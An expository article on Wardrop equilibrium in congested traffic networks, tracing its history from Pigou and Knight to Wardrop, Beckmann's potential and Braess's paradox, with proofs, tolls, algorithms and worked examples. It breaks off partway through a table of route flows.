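# Wardrop equilibrium: from parallel roads to general networks and aggregative games

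## Users, links and costs: from Pigou in 1920 to Wardrop in 1952

A Wardrop equilibrium is a division of traffic over a congested network in which no user could lower their cost by changing route while all the loads stay as they are. It is named after John Glen Wardrop, an English mathematician at the Road Research Laboratory, who stated the condition for an audience of road engineers in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952). Transport planners use the equilibrium to predict how drivers will spread over the roads after a city builds a bridge or sets a toll, and telecommunication researchers later applied it to packets of data, as Correa and Stier-Moses recount in *Wardrop Equilibria* (2010). The mathematics applies to any setting with a very large number of users, each too small to affect congestion alone, and options that get worse as more users take them.

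### The model

A *link* is one road, channel or time slot with its own cost. A *route* is a chain of links from an origin to a destination, and the *demand* is the total amount of traffic that must travel from the one to the other. Write $d_k$ for the demand of origin–destination pair $k$, $R_k$ for the set of routes that join the pair, and $h_r$ for the amount of traffic on route $r$. These amounts cannot be negative, and they must add up to the demand:

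$$h_r \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{r \in R_k} h_r = d_k .$$

The *load* on link $a$, written $x_a$, is all the traffic that passes over it, whichever routes that traffic is following. A cost function $c_a$ gives the cost of using the link at each load. In road models this is mostly travel time, and planners can include a toll by converting money into minutes. Correa and Stier-Moses ask only that the function be continuous, never negative and never decreasing. The cost of a route is the sum over its links:

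$$c_r = \sum_{a \in r} c_a(x_a).$$

Writing $c_a(x_a)$ assumes that costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of using a link depends only on that link's load. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, treat this as the standard model, and much of the theory depends on it. The assumption often fails on real roads, where oncoming traffic on a two-way street or cross traffic at a junction can slow a driver.

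A *parallel network* has one origin and one destination, joined by links that are each a complete route. If costs are separable, the cost of each route therefore depends only on its own traffic. On a general network, two routes may share a link, and then traffic on one route raises the cost of the other, even if every link's cost is separable.

The users form a continuum, which can be pictured as a line segment whose length is the demand. Each user is a point on the segment, and the load on a link is the total length of the set of users on it. A single point has length zero, so a user who switches links changes neither load. The user can therefore take the loads as given, because the cost of the new link is exactly the same before and after the switch. For real traffic this is an approximation, and with continuous cost functions it improves as the number of users grows and each user's share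 of the demand shrinks.

In a Nash equilibrium among finitely many players, by contrast, each player accounts for their own effect on the loads when considering a switch. Suppose three drivers share two identical links, and the cost of each link equals the number of drivers on it. With two drivers on one link and one on the other, the costs are 2 and 1, yet nobody gains by moving, because a driver who left the busier link would still face a cost of 2. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) likewise notes that with whole vehicles there may be no assignment that makes the costs exactly equal.

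### Two roads

Users with a total demand of 1 choose between two parallel links. The first link has a cost of 1 whatever its load, and the second has a cost equal to its load, $x$. If any users take the first link, then $x$ is below 1, and they could lower their cost by switching to the second. So at equilibrium everyone takes the second link, at a cost of 1.

Now split the traffic evenly. Users on the first link still pay 1, users on the second pay 1/2, and the average is 3/4. Nobody is worse off than at equilibrium and half the users pay half as much. No other split has a lower average: the total cost is $(1-x) + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 1/2$. But the even split will not survive if users choose for themselves, since everyone on the first link could halve their cost by moving. Each user who joins the second link slows down the others there, and this delay is no part of the joiner's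 own cost. (How bad the gap can get on an arbitrary network is the subject of the price of anarchy, which researchers took up from 1999.)

The same two links show why widening a road can fail to speed anyone up. When demand is 2, one unit of traffic uses each link at equilibrium, and everyone's cost is 1. If engineers widen the second link so that its cost falls from $x$ to $2x/3$, half a unit of traffic moves from the first link to the second, raising the second link's load to 1.5 and its cost back to 1. As long as anyone still uses the constant-cost link at equilibrium, everyone's cost equals the cost of that link. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* calls this the "Knight-Pigou-Downs" paradox, after three economists who discovered it separately.

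Economists and computer scientists usually credit the two-link example to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, but its numbers came later. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints Pigou's full five-sentence passage from 1920. In it, two roads lead from A to D, one through B and one through C. Pigou wrote that traffic, left alone, would divide so that the "trouble" of driving a representative cart was equal on both, which is the equal-cost condition. He also saw that this division can be wasteful. In some circumstances, moving a few carts from B to C would greatly reduce the trouble on B and add only a little on C, and a well-chosen tax on B would bring this about.

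In McDonald's reconstruction of the dispute, however, Pigou's roads stood for industries, and the example was supposed to prove that a competitive industry whose costs rise with output always produces too much. That general claim was wrong. Frank Knight, an American economist, reworked the example in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924), with trucks in place of carts. One road is broad, badly surfaced and never congested, and the other is good but narrow. Trucks crowd onto the narrow road until the two are equally profitable. The constant-cost link comes from Knight's broad road, so the modern example with costs 1 and $x$ is closer to his version than to Pigou's. Knight concluded, contrary to Pigou, that a private owner of the narrow road would charge exactly the rent that limits its use to the socially best level. Pigou removed the two roads from the second edition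 of the book, and according to McDonald, transport economists did not take them up again until 1954.

The idea predates Pigou. Boyce and colleagues trace the two-link problem to the German geographer J. G. Kohl in 1841. Correa and Stier-Moses consider Kohl's and Knight's notion identical to Wardrop's first principle, and they credit Knight with calling the resulting traffic pattern an equilibrium.

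### Wardrop's two criteria

Wardrop seems to have come to the question through traffic engineering. The eleven items in the 1952 paper's reference list are works on traffic and statistics, and none is by Kohl, Pigou or Knight. Most of the paper deals with speeds, overtaking, traffic signals and the statistics of before-and-after studies. The part on alternative routes takes up less than five pages and starts from a practical problem with how engineers judged proposed roads. They guessed the speeds on the new road and then assumed that every vehicle would take the quickest route. But speed depends on traffic, so the guessed speeds are no longer right once vehicles move to the new road.

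Wardrop considered a given amount of traffic with any number of alternative routes from one origin to one destination, and assumed that the speed on each route falls in a straight line as its traffic grows. Since journey time is length divided by speed, the time on route $i$ is

$$c_i(x_i) = \frac{b_i}{1 - x_i/p_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the traffic added to whatever was on the route already, $b_i$ is the journey time when nothing is added, and $p_i$ is the added load at which the speed would drop to zero. In the vocabulary above this is a parallel network with separable costs, though Wardrop did not pick out either feature as an assumption.

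Wardrop then proposed two criteria for dividing the traffic among routes. Under the first, every route in use takes equally long, and a "single vehicle" that tried an unused route would take longer. Under the second, "the average journey time is a minimum". Wardrop thought the first quite likely in practice, because traffic might settle into a state where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". The second is the efficient one, because it minimises the vehicle-hours spent on the journey. The criteria are now known as Wardrop's first and second principles, and the corresponding states are called user equilibrium and system optimum.

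As a formula, the first principle requires that, for every origin–destination pair $k$ and all routes $r$ and $q$ in $R_k$,

$$h_r > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c_r \le c_q .$$

At equilibrium, every route in use costs no more than any other route, so all routes in use cost the same. The formula, which Correa and Stier-Moses give in this form, also allows an unused route to cost the same as the used ones, whereas Wardrop wrote that the used routes cost "less than" unused ones. The weaker condition is needed for the two links with costs 1 and $x$. When all the traffic takes the second link, both links cost 1, so Wardrop's strict inequality would rule out this equilibrium and leave the example with none.

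The "single vehicle" in Wardrop's first criterion already has size zero. To decide whether a route stays empty, Wardrop compared the common journey time with $b_i$, the time on that route when the added load is zero. This comparison assumes that a vehicle trying the route does not slow itself down.

### Solving for the two divisions

Under the first criterion the solution is short. Number the routes from the fastest when empty to the slowest. If the common journey time is $t$, the routes in use are exactly those with $b_i$ below $t$, because no route can be quicker than it is when empty, and any route with $b_i$ below $t$ would attract traffic. Turning the cost formula around gives the load on each route in use,

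$$x_i = p_i\left(1 - \frac{b_i}{t}\right).$$

Adding these up gives the total traffic for each value of $t$, and one looks for the $t$ whose total matches the actual demand.

For the second criterion Wardrop asked when moving a tiny amount of traffic from one route to another leaves the total time unchanged. This happens when $d(x_i c_i)/dx_i$, the increase in total time from a little more traffic on route $i$, is the same on every route in use. With Wardrop's cost function that derivative is $b_i/(1 - x_i/p_i)^2$. Calling its common value $E$, the loads are

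$$x_i = p_i\left(1 - \sqrt{b_i/E}\right).$$

An invented example shows how the two divisions differ. Suppose two routes take 10 and 15 minutes when empty, $p_i$ is 600 vehicles an hour on both, and 400 vehicles an hour want to travel.

| | First criterion | Second criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand at which the slower route comes into use (vehicles an hour) | 200 | 110 |
| Loads on the faster and slower route (vehicles an hour) | 280 and 120 | 240 and 160 |
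| Journey times (minutes) | 18.75 on both | 16.7 and 20.4 |
| Average time (minutes) | 18.75 | 18.2 |

The efficient division starts sending traffic to the slower road at a much lower total flow, and it leaves 160 vehicles an hour on a route where each driver could save almost four minutes by switching. It reduces the average journey time by about 3 per cent. Wardrop plotted both averages for a hypothetical case with three routes and likewise found the advantage of the second criterion "not very great". His remark applied only to that example, and with the costs 1 and $x$ the saving is a quarter.

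Later writers have sometimes treated the two criteria as one. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) attributes to Wardrop the view that equilibrium minimizes average travel time. In 1952, Wardrop presented the criteria as alternatives, solved them separately and got different answers.

### What Wardrop assumed

Wardrop's first criterion was a hypothesis about drivers, and he gave no argument that traffic would reach the state it describes. Traffic may not reach it if drivers' information arrives late. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* describes an earlier simulation with two equivalent routes in which drivers learned only the travel time of the last car to finish each one. The travel times on the two routes kept oscillating and never settled at equal values.

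Wardrop also assumed that drivers care only about time, though he conceded that the state of the roads and the comfort of driving matter too and are hard to allow for. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, lists the tacit simplification that all travellers choose by the same criterion.

Separability, the assumption that the delay on a road depends only on that road's own traffic, causes the most difficulty later. The 1952 paper contains a counterexample. In the pages on traffic signals, Wardrop calculated the delay at an ideal signal that adjusts its cycle to the traffic. More vehicles on either road lengthen the cycle, so the delay on one road depends on the traffic on the other. The pages on alternative routes leave out this kind of interaction.

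Wardrop wrote only one short paragraph on networks, where routes share links. He said the problem "becomes very complicated" and suggested that the same two criteria might serve between any two points. He did not prove that a division satisfying the first criterion exists on a network, argue that there is only one, or give a method for finding it. Trying out values of $t$ works on parallel routes because that single number determines every load. The practical networks that IMA cites have more than a million origin–destination pairs and a billion routes in use.

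## 1956: equilibrium as a minimisation problem, and why parallel links are easy

At the Cowles Commission, an economics institute then at the University of Chicago, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten had been working since 1951 on the network problem that Wardrop left open. Their *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955) presents a single function of the link loads that is smallest exactly at equilibrium. The RAND Corporation issued it as a report, and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956. It had eight favourable reviews, but according to Boyce and colleagues no reviewer saw the importance of the network result, and researchers took more than a decade to pick it up.

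*The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network* (Beckmann and McGuire, 1955), a shorter paper from the same project, describes equilibrium in words. It imagines a road carrying 600 vehicles an hour, which congestion slows to 30 miles an hour. If 700 drivers an hour would take the road at that speed, traffic will grow and slow down. If only 500 would, traffic will thin and speed up. The road is in equilibrium when exactly 600 drivers an hour choose it at 30 miles an hour.

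In this description, as in the book's main model, the number of travellers responds to congestion. Boyce and colleagues point out that the three authors discussed fixed demand but did not formulate it mathematically. Jorgensen formulated it independently in a 1963 master's thesis. Fixed demand is the simpler case, and adding one link for each origin–destination pair reduces variable demand to it.

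### The potential

For any feasible loads $x$, define

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_a \int_0^{x_a} c_a(z)\,dz .$$

This is the Beckmann potential. Each integral is the area under a link's cost curve, from zero up to the link's load. If users joined the link one after another, and each incurred only the cost at the moment of joining, not the delays caused by later arrivals, the integral would be their total cost. Users in the model do not incur costs this way, and none of them tries to make $\Phi$ small. The book compared this minimisation with mechanics, where equilibria also solve minimum or maximum problems, a fact that had prompted "some speculation about nature's grand design".

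Suppose that costs are separable, continuous and nondecreasing. Then feasible loads are a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if they minimise $\Phi$ over all feasible loads.

The proof starts with what happens to $\Phi$ when a little traffic changes route. Because costs are separable, each load appears in only one term of the sum, and the slope of that term is $c_a(x_a)$. Traffic on route $r$ adds to the load of every link on the route, so

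$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial h_r} = \sum_{a\in r} c_a(x_a) = c_r .$$

Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of flow from route $r$ to route $q$ therefore changes $\Phi$ by about $\varepsilon(c_q - c_r)$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the change in cost for a driver who switches from $r$ to $q$.

The optimality conditions for minimising $\Phi$, with the demands fixed and no negative traffic, are that each origin–destination pair $k$ has a number $\tau_k$ such that every route $r$ in $R_k$ satisfies

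$$c_r \ge \tau_k, \qquad h_r\,(c_r - \tau_k) = 0 .$$

The multiplier on the demand constraint is $\tau_k$. The second condition makes every route with traffic on it cost exactly $\tau_k$, and the first ensures that no route costs less. Together they are Wardrop's first principle. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, says that the conditions Kuhn and Tucker published in 1951 for constrained optimisation coincide with Wardrop's rule.

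We still have to check that the conditions hold at the minimisers of $\Phi$ and nowhere else. Every minimiser satisfies them, because if some route $r$ carried traffic while a cheaper route $q$ joined the same origin and destination, moving a little traffic from $r$ to $q$ would lower $\Phi$.

The other direction, which Cominetti (2020) proves in *Non-Atomic Routing Games*, takes two steps. Let $x$ be the equilibrium loads and $x'$ any other feasible loads, and freeze every link's cost at its equilibrium value. At equilibrium each user of pair $k$ pays $\tau_k$, the lowest cost on offer. Under the other division, at the same frozen costs, nobody can pay less than that. So the total bill for $x'$ is at least the bill for $x$:

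$$\sum_a c_a(x_a)\,(x'_a - x_a) \ge 0 .$$

This is a *variational inequality*: at the equilibrium costs, no feasible change of loads lowers the total bill.

The second step uses the assumption that costs never decrease. If $x'_a$ is larger than $x_a$, the cost is at least $c_a(x_a)$ all the way from one to the other. If it is smaller, the cost is at most $c_a(x_a)$ all the way down. In both cases

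$$\int_{x_a}^{x'_a} c_a(z)\,dz \;\ge\; c_a(x_a)\,(x'_a - x_a).$$

Summing this over the links gives $\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ on the left and the sum from the variational inequality on the right. That sum is nonnegative, so $\Phi(x') \ge \Phi(x)$ for every feasible $x'$, and the equilibrium is a minimiser.

The two assumptions enter at different places. Nondecreasing costs matter only in the last step. Without them a minimiser of $\Phi$ is still an equilibrium, as Correa and Stier-Moses note, but there can be equilibria that are not minimisers. With two links that each cost $2 - x$ and a demand of 1, the even split equalises the costs, yet $\Phi$ is at its largest there. Separability enters at the very beginning. If one link's cost depended on another link's load, there might be no function at all whose slopes are the link costs. (There still is one when the interactions are symmetric, a case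 that researchers worked out in the early 1970s.)

### Existence and uniqueness

An equilibrium exists because $\Phi$ is continuous and the feasible loads form a closed and bounded set, on which any continuous function has a minimum. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* also proves existence using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. That proof does not use $\Phi$ and needs only continuous costs.

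For uniqueness, suppose that $x$ and $x'$ are both equilibria. Each satisfies its own variational inequality with the other as the alternative, and adding the two gives

$$\sum_a \big(c_a(x_a) - c_a(x'_a)\big)\,(x'_a - x_a) \ge 0 .$$

But costs never decrease as load increases, so wherever $x'_a$ is the larger load, $c_a(x'_a)$ is at least $c_a(x_a)$, and no term in this sum can be positive. Every term must then be zero, so $c_a(x_a) = c_a(x'_a)$ on every link. All equilibria therefore have the same link costs, and hence the same travel cost for each origin–destination pair. If the cost functions are strictly increasing, equal costs imply equal loads, so the equilibrium loads are unique.

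Two parallel links that both cost 1 at any load show why the loads need the stronger assumption. Any split is an equilibrium, although everyone pays 1 in all of them. In road models the stronger assumption usually holds. A common choice is the formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads,

$$c_a(x_a) = t_a\left[1 + 0.15\left(\frac{x_a}{C_a}\right)^4\right],$$

where $t_a$ is the travel time on the empty link and $C_a$ its capacity. *Calibrating demand models versus adjusting OD matrices with traffic counts* (2026) uses it on every link of two test networks. The formula rises strictly with the load, so the prediction for each road is a single number. Planners need this, since they use equilibrium loads to rank projects, and two different equilibria could rank the same projects differently. Uniqueness stops at the links, though: when routes share links, many divisions of traffic among the routes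 can produce the same loads.

### Total cost and the toll that corrects it

The total cost of a division of traffic, which Wardrop's second principle minimises, is

$$T(x) = \sum_a x_a\,c_a(x_a).$$

For the two roads with costs 1 and $x$ and a demand of 1, total cost is $(1-x) + x^2$ and the potential is $(1-x) + x^2/2$. Total cost is smallest at the efficient split, $x = 1/2$, but the factor of one half moves the minimum of the potential to $x = 1$, where everyone takes the second road.

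The general comparison comes from the slopes. Where $c_a$ has a slope $c_a'$, an extra user on link $a$ raises total cost by

$$c_a(x_a) + x_a\,c_a'(x_a).$$

The first term is the extra user's own cost. The second is the delay that user causes everyone else, adding $c_a'$ to the cost of each of the $x_a$ users on the link. Economists call the sum the marginal cost. Since $x_a c_a(x_a)$ is the integral of marginal cost from 0 to $x_a$, total cost is the Beckmann potential of a network in which each link's cost is replaced by its marginal cost. Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*, describe a system optimum as a Wardrop equilibrium with respect to marginal costs.

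So a toll can make users choose the efficient division. Let $x^*$ be loads that minimise total cost, and charge every user of link $a$ the fixed amount $x^*_a\,c_a'(x^*_a)$, in the same units as the cost. At the loads $x^*$, the cost of each link including the toll equals its marginal cost. The optimality conditions for $T$ are then the equilibrium conditions for the tolled network, so no user gains by switching. If the costs are strictly increasing, $x^*$ is the only equilibrium with those tolls.

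Beckmann and colleagues called such charges "efficiency tolls" and defined each driver's toll as "his contribution to the total cost of others". According to Nagurney, they meant the tolls to get the best use out of a network, not to pay for building it.

In the two-road example, the right toll is 1/2 on the second link. Users then compare 1 with $x + 1/2$, and the traffic divides evenly. Everyone's cost including the toll is still 1. Average travel cost has fallen from 1 to 3/4, but the whole saving goes to the toll collector, who takes 1/2 from half the users. Drivers are better off only if they get some of the revenue back.

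The same formula gives tolls for the earlier example, in which 400 vehicles an hour share two routes that take 10 and 15 minutes when empty. The tolls are worth about 11.2 minutes on the faster route and 7.4 on the slower. While demand is fixed, only the difference between the tolls affects route choice, so a toll worth about 3.7 minutes on the faster route alone would split the traffic the same way. When demand can vary, the level of the tolls matters too, because some people will stay at home if every route becomes more expensive.

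Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, each of these tolls is four times the driver's own congestion delay. On a link loaded to capacity, congestion adds 15 per cent to the travel time, and the toll is equivalent to another 60 per cent of the empty-road time.

No toll is needed if every link's cost is a multiple of the same power of its load, say $c_a(x_a) = b_a x_a^n$, because total cost is then $n+1$ times the potential, so the equilibrium already minimises it. The equilibrium in the two-road example is inefficient because one link congests and the other does not.

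### Why parallel links are easier still

On a general network the minimisation has to settle all the loads together. On a parallel network one number is enough: the common cost, $L$, which Wardrop had used for one particular cost formula. With any separable, strictly increasing costs, $L$ fixes the load on every link:

$$x_a(L) = \begin{cases} c_a^{-1}(L) & \text{if } L > c_a(0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

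Here the inverse cost function $c_a^{-1}(L)$ gives the load at which link $a$ has cost $L$. We find the equilibrium by raising $L$ from the cost of the cheapest empty link until the loads add up to the demand.

Take three links with costs $2x$, $1+x$ and $4+x$. The first has load $L/2$. The second has load $L-1$ once $L$ passes 1, and the third has load $L-4$ once $L$ passes 4. The total load is therefore

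$$S(L) = \begin{cases} L/2 & 0 \le L \le 1,\\ 3L/2 - 1 & 1 \le L \le 4,\\ 5L/2 - 5 & L \ge 4.\end{cases}$$

If demand is 2, the middle line gives $L = 2$ and loads of 1, 1 and 0. Nobody uses the third link because its travel time is 4 even when empty. If demand is 6, the middle line would give $L \approx 4.67$, which is outside its range, so the third link must be used. The last line gives $L = 4.4$ and loads of 2.2, 3.4 and 0.4.

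| Demand | Common cost $L$ | Load on $2x$ | Load on $1+x$ | Load on $4+x$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

With parallel links, more demand never reduces the load on any link, and an extra link never raises anyone's cost. When demand rises, $L$ must rise to accommodate it, and every $x_a(L)$ either rises with $L$ or stays at zero. An extra link either increases the total load at a given $L$ or leaves it unchanged, so the links together reach the demand at the same $L$ or a lower one. At a demand of 6, closing the third link would raise everyone's cost from 4.4 to about 4.67, including for the great majority who never use it. At a demand of 2, closing it would make no difference. Both results can fail when routes share links. A new link can then make everyone worse off, as Braess showed in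 1968, and more demand can reduce the traffic on some link.

A link with a constant cost needs slightly different treatment, because its cost does not determine its load. $L$ cannot exceed that cost, as in the road-widening example, and the link takes any traffic beyond what the other links carry at that cost.

The same procedure gives the efficient division if marginal costs replace costs. The marginal costs of the three links are $4x$, $1+2x$ and $4+2x$. At a demand of 6, the common marginal cost is 6.8 and the loads are 1.7, 2.9 and 1.4. The total cost is 24.65, compared with 26.4 at equilibrium. Tolls of 3.4, 2.9 and 1.4 on the respective links produce this division.

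Variable demand is no harder. If $D(L)$ people travel when the trip costs $L$, the equilibrium is where the supply curve crosses the demand curve, $S(L) = D(L)$. Nagurney credits Gartner (1980) with showing how to turn variable demand on a general network into fixed demand. The method adds a link from the origin to the destination that stands for staying at home, and treats everyone who might travel as the fixed demand. The cost of the extra link is the value of the trip forgone. It rises with the link's load because the people who care least about the trip are the first to give it up.

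There is another way to see why a single number is enough. Cominetti presents a version of the minimisation problem, due to Fukushima (1984), in which the unknowns are the link costs instead of the loads. A general network has one such unknown for each link. On a parallel network they collapse into $L$, and the function to minimise becomes

$$\int_0^L S(z)\,dz - dL,$$

where $d$ is the demand. Its slope is $S(L) - d$, which is zero exactly when the loads add up to the demand.

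Klimm and Warode studied how the equilibrium changes as demand grows. When the cost functions are piecewise linear, the loads change linearly with demand between breakpoints. The three-link example has only two breakpoints, at demands of 0.5 and 5, where the second and third links come into use. On general networks the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with network size, so even writing down the solution can take too long.

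### Computing equilibria on large networks

Beckmann and colleagues proposed no algorithm. They explained in interviews in 1998 and 1999, reported by Boyce and colleagues, that they had seen the need for one but thought computers were too primitive. The shorter paper by Beckmann and McGuire does describe a procedure for working on paper: find the quickest routes at the current speeds, send all the traffic along them, work out the new speeds, and repeat. This process may never end, although they argued that the existence of an equilibrium ensures that it will. If all the traffic starts on one of two identical links, the empty link is quicker, so everyone moves to it, and in the next round everyone moves back.

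The standard remedy is to move only some of the traffic, and the potential determines how much. LeBlanc, Morlok and Pierskalla adopted this method in 1975 from a general algorithm that Frank and Wolfe had published in 1956. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the cost of every link at the current loads, and find the quickest route for each origin–destination pair.
2. Work out the loads that would result if all traffic took those routes.
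3. Move the current loads part of the way towards these new loads, stopping at the point where $\Phi$ is smallest.

On the two identical links, step 3 stops halfway and reaches the equilibrium in one round. The method never lists all the routes, because step 1 searches only for the quickest ones. Between rounds, a computer needs to store only one load per link. This matters for a city such as Santiago, which Cominetti models with 7,636 links and 29,000 origin–destination pairs. The full minimisation problem then has about 220 million variables, roughly one for every combination of link and pair.

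To judge how close the loads are to equilibrium, modellers use the relative gap, which *Calibrating demand models versus adjusting OD matrices with traffic counts* defines as

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_a c_a(x_a)\,x_a - \sum_k d_k\,\tau_k(x)}{\sum_a c_a(x_a)\,x_a},$$

where $\tau_k(x)$ is the cost of the cheapest route for pair $k$ at the current loads. It is the share of total travel time that drivers would save if they could all switch to the quickest routes without changing any travel times. It is zero only at equilibrium. The numerator is also an upper limit on how far $\Phi$ is above its minimum, by the same inequality that completed the proof, so a modeller can tell how good a solution is without knowing the true one.

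The Frank–Wolfe method gets close to the equilibrium quickly and then slows down. Step 2 always puts each pair's traffic on a single route. Near equilibrium, several routes have almost the same travel time, so the target jumps from one to another and the loads zigzag. Later variants use the previous directions to choose each new one. *Urban Congestion Patterns under High Electric Vehicle Penetration* (2026) uses one of these, the bi-conjugate Frank–Wolfe algorithm, to compute equilibria for ten US cities.

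Other algorithms keep track of more than the link loads. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (2026) describes an early method, published by Dafermos in 1972, that moves traffic from the highest-cost route in use to the lowest-cost one. Such route-based methods can reach high accuracy but need a lot of memory. A compromise is to record each link's load separately for each origin. At equilibrium, the links that carry traffic from a given origin form no loops, and algorithms can use this to shift traffic efficiently.

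Most of the computing time goes into finding quickest routes, since most methods repeat the search from every origin in every round. *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment* (Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii, 2025) reduces this time by updating only the traffic from a random sample of origins in each round. The method clearly outperformed the classical one on large networks and had a smaller advantage on small ones, but it used more memory. The convergence proof does not guarantee fewer rounds when the sample is larger, so the evidence for the speed-up is experimental.

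Even so, according to *DiLLSUE* (2026), one scenario on a realistic planning network takes minutes to hours, and a large evaluation takes days to weeks. Some researchers have trained neural networks to predict the loads directly, but the predictions are approximate, and the traffic predicted to enter a junction may not equal the traffic predicted to leave it.

Speed matters most when the equilibrium is one step inside a larger calculation, such as choosing tolls when an operator cannot charge the ideal toll on every link. Masiha, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games*, illustrate the difficulty with two parallel links and a demand of 1. The first link's cost equals its load, and the second link's cost is a constant $\theta$ that the operator sets. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1, the load on the first link rises with it, but beyond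 1 everyone is already on the first link and raising $\theta$ further has no effect. The equilibrium's response has a kink wherever a link comes into use or drops out, so methods that rely on the slope of that response can go wrong. Masiha and colleagues' algorithm instead computes the equilibrium by Frank–Wolfe for pairs of slightly different settings and uses the difference in results to adjust the settings. On real road networks, it matched the accuracy of a slope-based method and ran orders of magnitude faster.

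## 1968 to 1980: routes that share links and costs that depend on other links

On parallel links with separable costs, traffic on one route never changes the cost of another. On a general network it can, because routes share links. It can also do so on parallel roads if their costs interact, for instance where they meet at a junction and each stream of traffic delays the other. The Beckmann potential still exists if routes affect each other only because they share links, but it may not exist if the cost of one link depends on the traffic on another.

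### A new road that slows everyone down

Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, was 29 when a seminar in Münster in 1967 got him interested in traffic. He published his paper in German the next year. According to *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"* (Nagurney and Boyce, 2005), he knew neither Wardrop's paper nor the book by Beckmann and colleagues, and rediscovered the minimisation result independently. English-speaking researchers heard of Braess's paper through a short note by Murchland in 1970, and could read it in full once Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated it as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

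The example has an origin $a$, a destination $z$ and two points between them, $b$ and $c$. Every link's cost is separable:

| Link | Cost at load $x$ |
| --- | --- |
| $a$ to $b$ | $10x$ |
| $c$ to $z$ | $10x$ |
| $a$ to $c$ | $50 + x$ |
| $b$ to $z$ | $50 + x$ |
| $b$ to $c$ (new) | $10 + x$ |

The demand is 6. Without the new link there are two routes, $abz$ and $acz$, which share no links. Half the traffic takes each, and everyone's cost is $30 + 53 = 83$.

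Now the link from $b$ to $c$ opens and creates a third route, $abcz$. At the old loads it would cost only $30 + 10 + 30 = 70$, so drivers switch to it. The switching stops when each route carries 2 units. The links $ab$ and $cz$ then have loads of 4 and cost 40 each. Routes $abz$ and $acz$ cost $40 + 52 = 92$, and $abcz$ costs $40 + 12 + 40 = 92$. Each driver's cost is 9 higher than before the link opened, and no driver can lower it by changing route.

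A new link adds feasible loads without removing any, so the minimum of $\Phi$ cannot rise. Here it falls from 399 to 386, while total cost rises from 498 to 552.

How much harm the link does depends on the demand. Braess worked out demands of 2, 6 and 20, and the case of 4 follows in the same way:

| Demand | Load on the new link | Cost per user without it | Cost per user with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
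| 2 | 2 | 61 | 52 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 72 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 83 | 92 |
| 20 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The link helps when traffic is light, hurts at demands between about 2.6 and 8.9, and stands empty above that. So more demand can reduce the load on a link, which never happens on parallel links. Braess drew a practical warning from this. A procedure then in circulation split the demand into small instalments and sent each along whatever route was quickest at the time. At a demand of 20 the first instalments choose $abcz$, which should end up empty, and the procedure never takes them off again. Making the instalments smaller does not help. (Nagurney and Boyce describe the procedure as Braess's own proposal, but the 1968 paper brings it up as one that fails.)

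The economist Igal Milchtaich later proved that Braess's paradox cannot occur in networks built only by joining links end to end and side by side.

### How routes become coupled

Let $A$ be a matrix with a row for each link and a column for each route, containing 1 where the link lies on the route and 0 elsewhere. If $h$ lists the traffic on each route, the link loads are $x = Ah$, and the route costs are

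$$C(h) = A^{\mathsf T} c(Ah).$$

Differentiating gives the effect of each route's traffic on each route's cost:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h} = A^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{diag}(c')\,A .$$

The middle matrix is diagonal because link costs are separable. The product's entry for routes $r$ and $q$ is the sum of the slopes $c_a'$ over the links that both routes use, so the product is usually not diagonal. On a parallel network, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the product is diagonal and each route's cost depends only on its own flow.

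In Braess's network, with the routes in the order $abz$, $acz$, $abcz$, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 & 0 & 10\\ 0 & 11 & 10\\ 10 & 10 & 21\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two old routes don't affect each other's costs, but each shares a steep link with the new one. The matrix shows step by step how the paradox arises. At the old loads, the three routes cost 83, 83 and 70. If one unit of traffic switches from $abz$ to $abcz$, the costs change by the third column minus the first, which is $-1$, $+10$ and $+11$. The routes now cost 82, 93 and 81. The drivers who switched have cut their cost by 2, while the cost to those who stayed on $acz$ has risen by 10. Their best reply is to switch to $abcz$ as well. When one unit of them does, the costs change by $+10$, $-1$ and $+11$, and all three routes cost 92.

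For all this coupling, the matrix has two reassuring properties. It is symmetric, because a link that $r$ shares with $q$ is a link that $q$ shares with $r$. And for any change $v$ in the route flows,

$$v^{\mathsf T} A^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{diag}(c')\,A\,v = \sum_a c_a'\,(Av)_a^2 ,$$

which is never negative if costs never decrease. So $\Phi$ is still convex when we write it as a function of the route flows. But the sum can be zero although $v$ is not. That happens if the changes in route flows cancel out on every link, so that $Av = 0$.

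### One set of loads, many route flows

Suppose two identical links, upper and lower, lead from the origin to a midpoint, and another identical pair leads from there to the destination. All four costs rise strictly with load, and the demand is 2. At equilibrium each link has a load of 1. There are four routes, and for any $t$ between 0 and 1 the following flows produce those loads:

| Route | Flow |
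| --- | --- |
| upper, then upper | $t$ |
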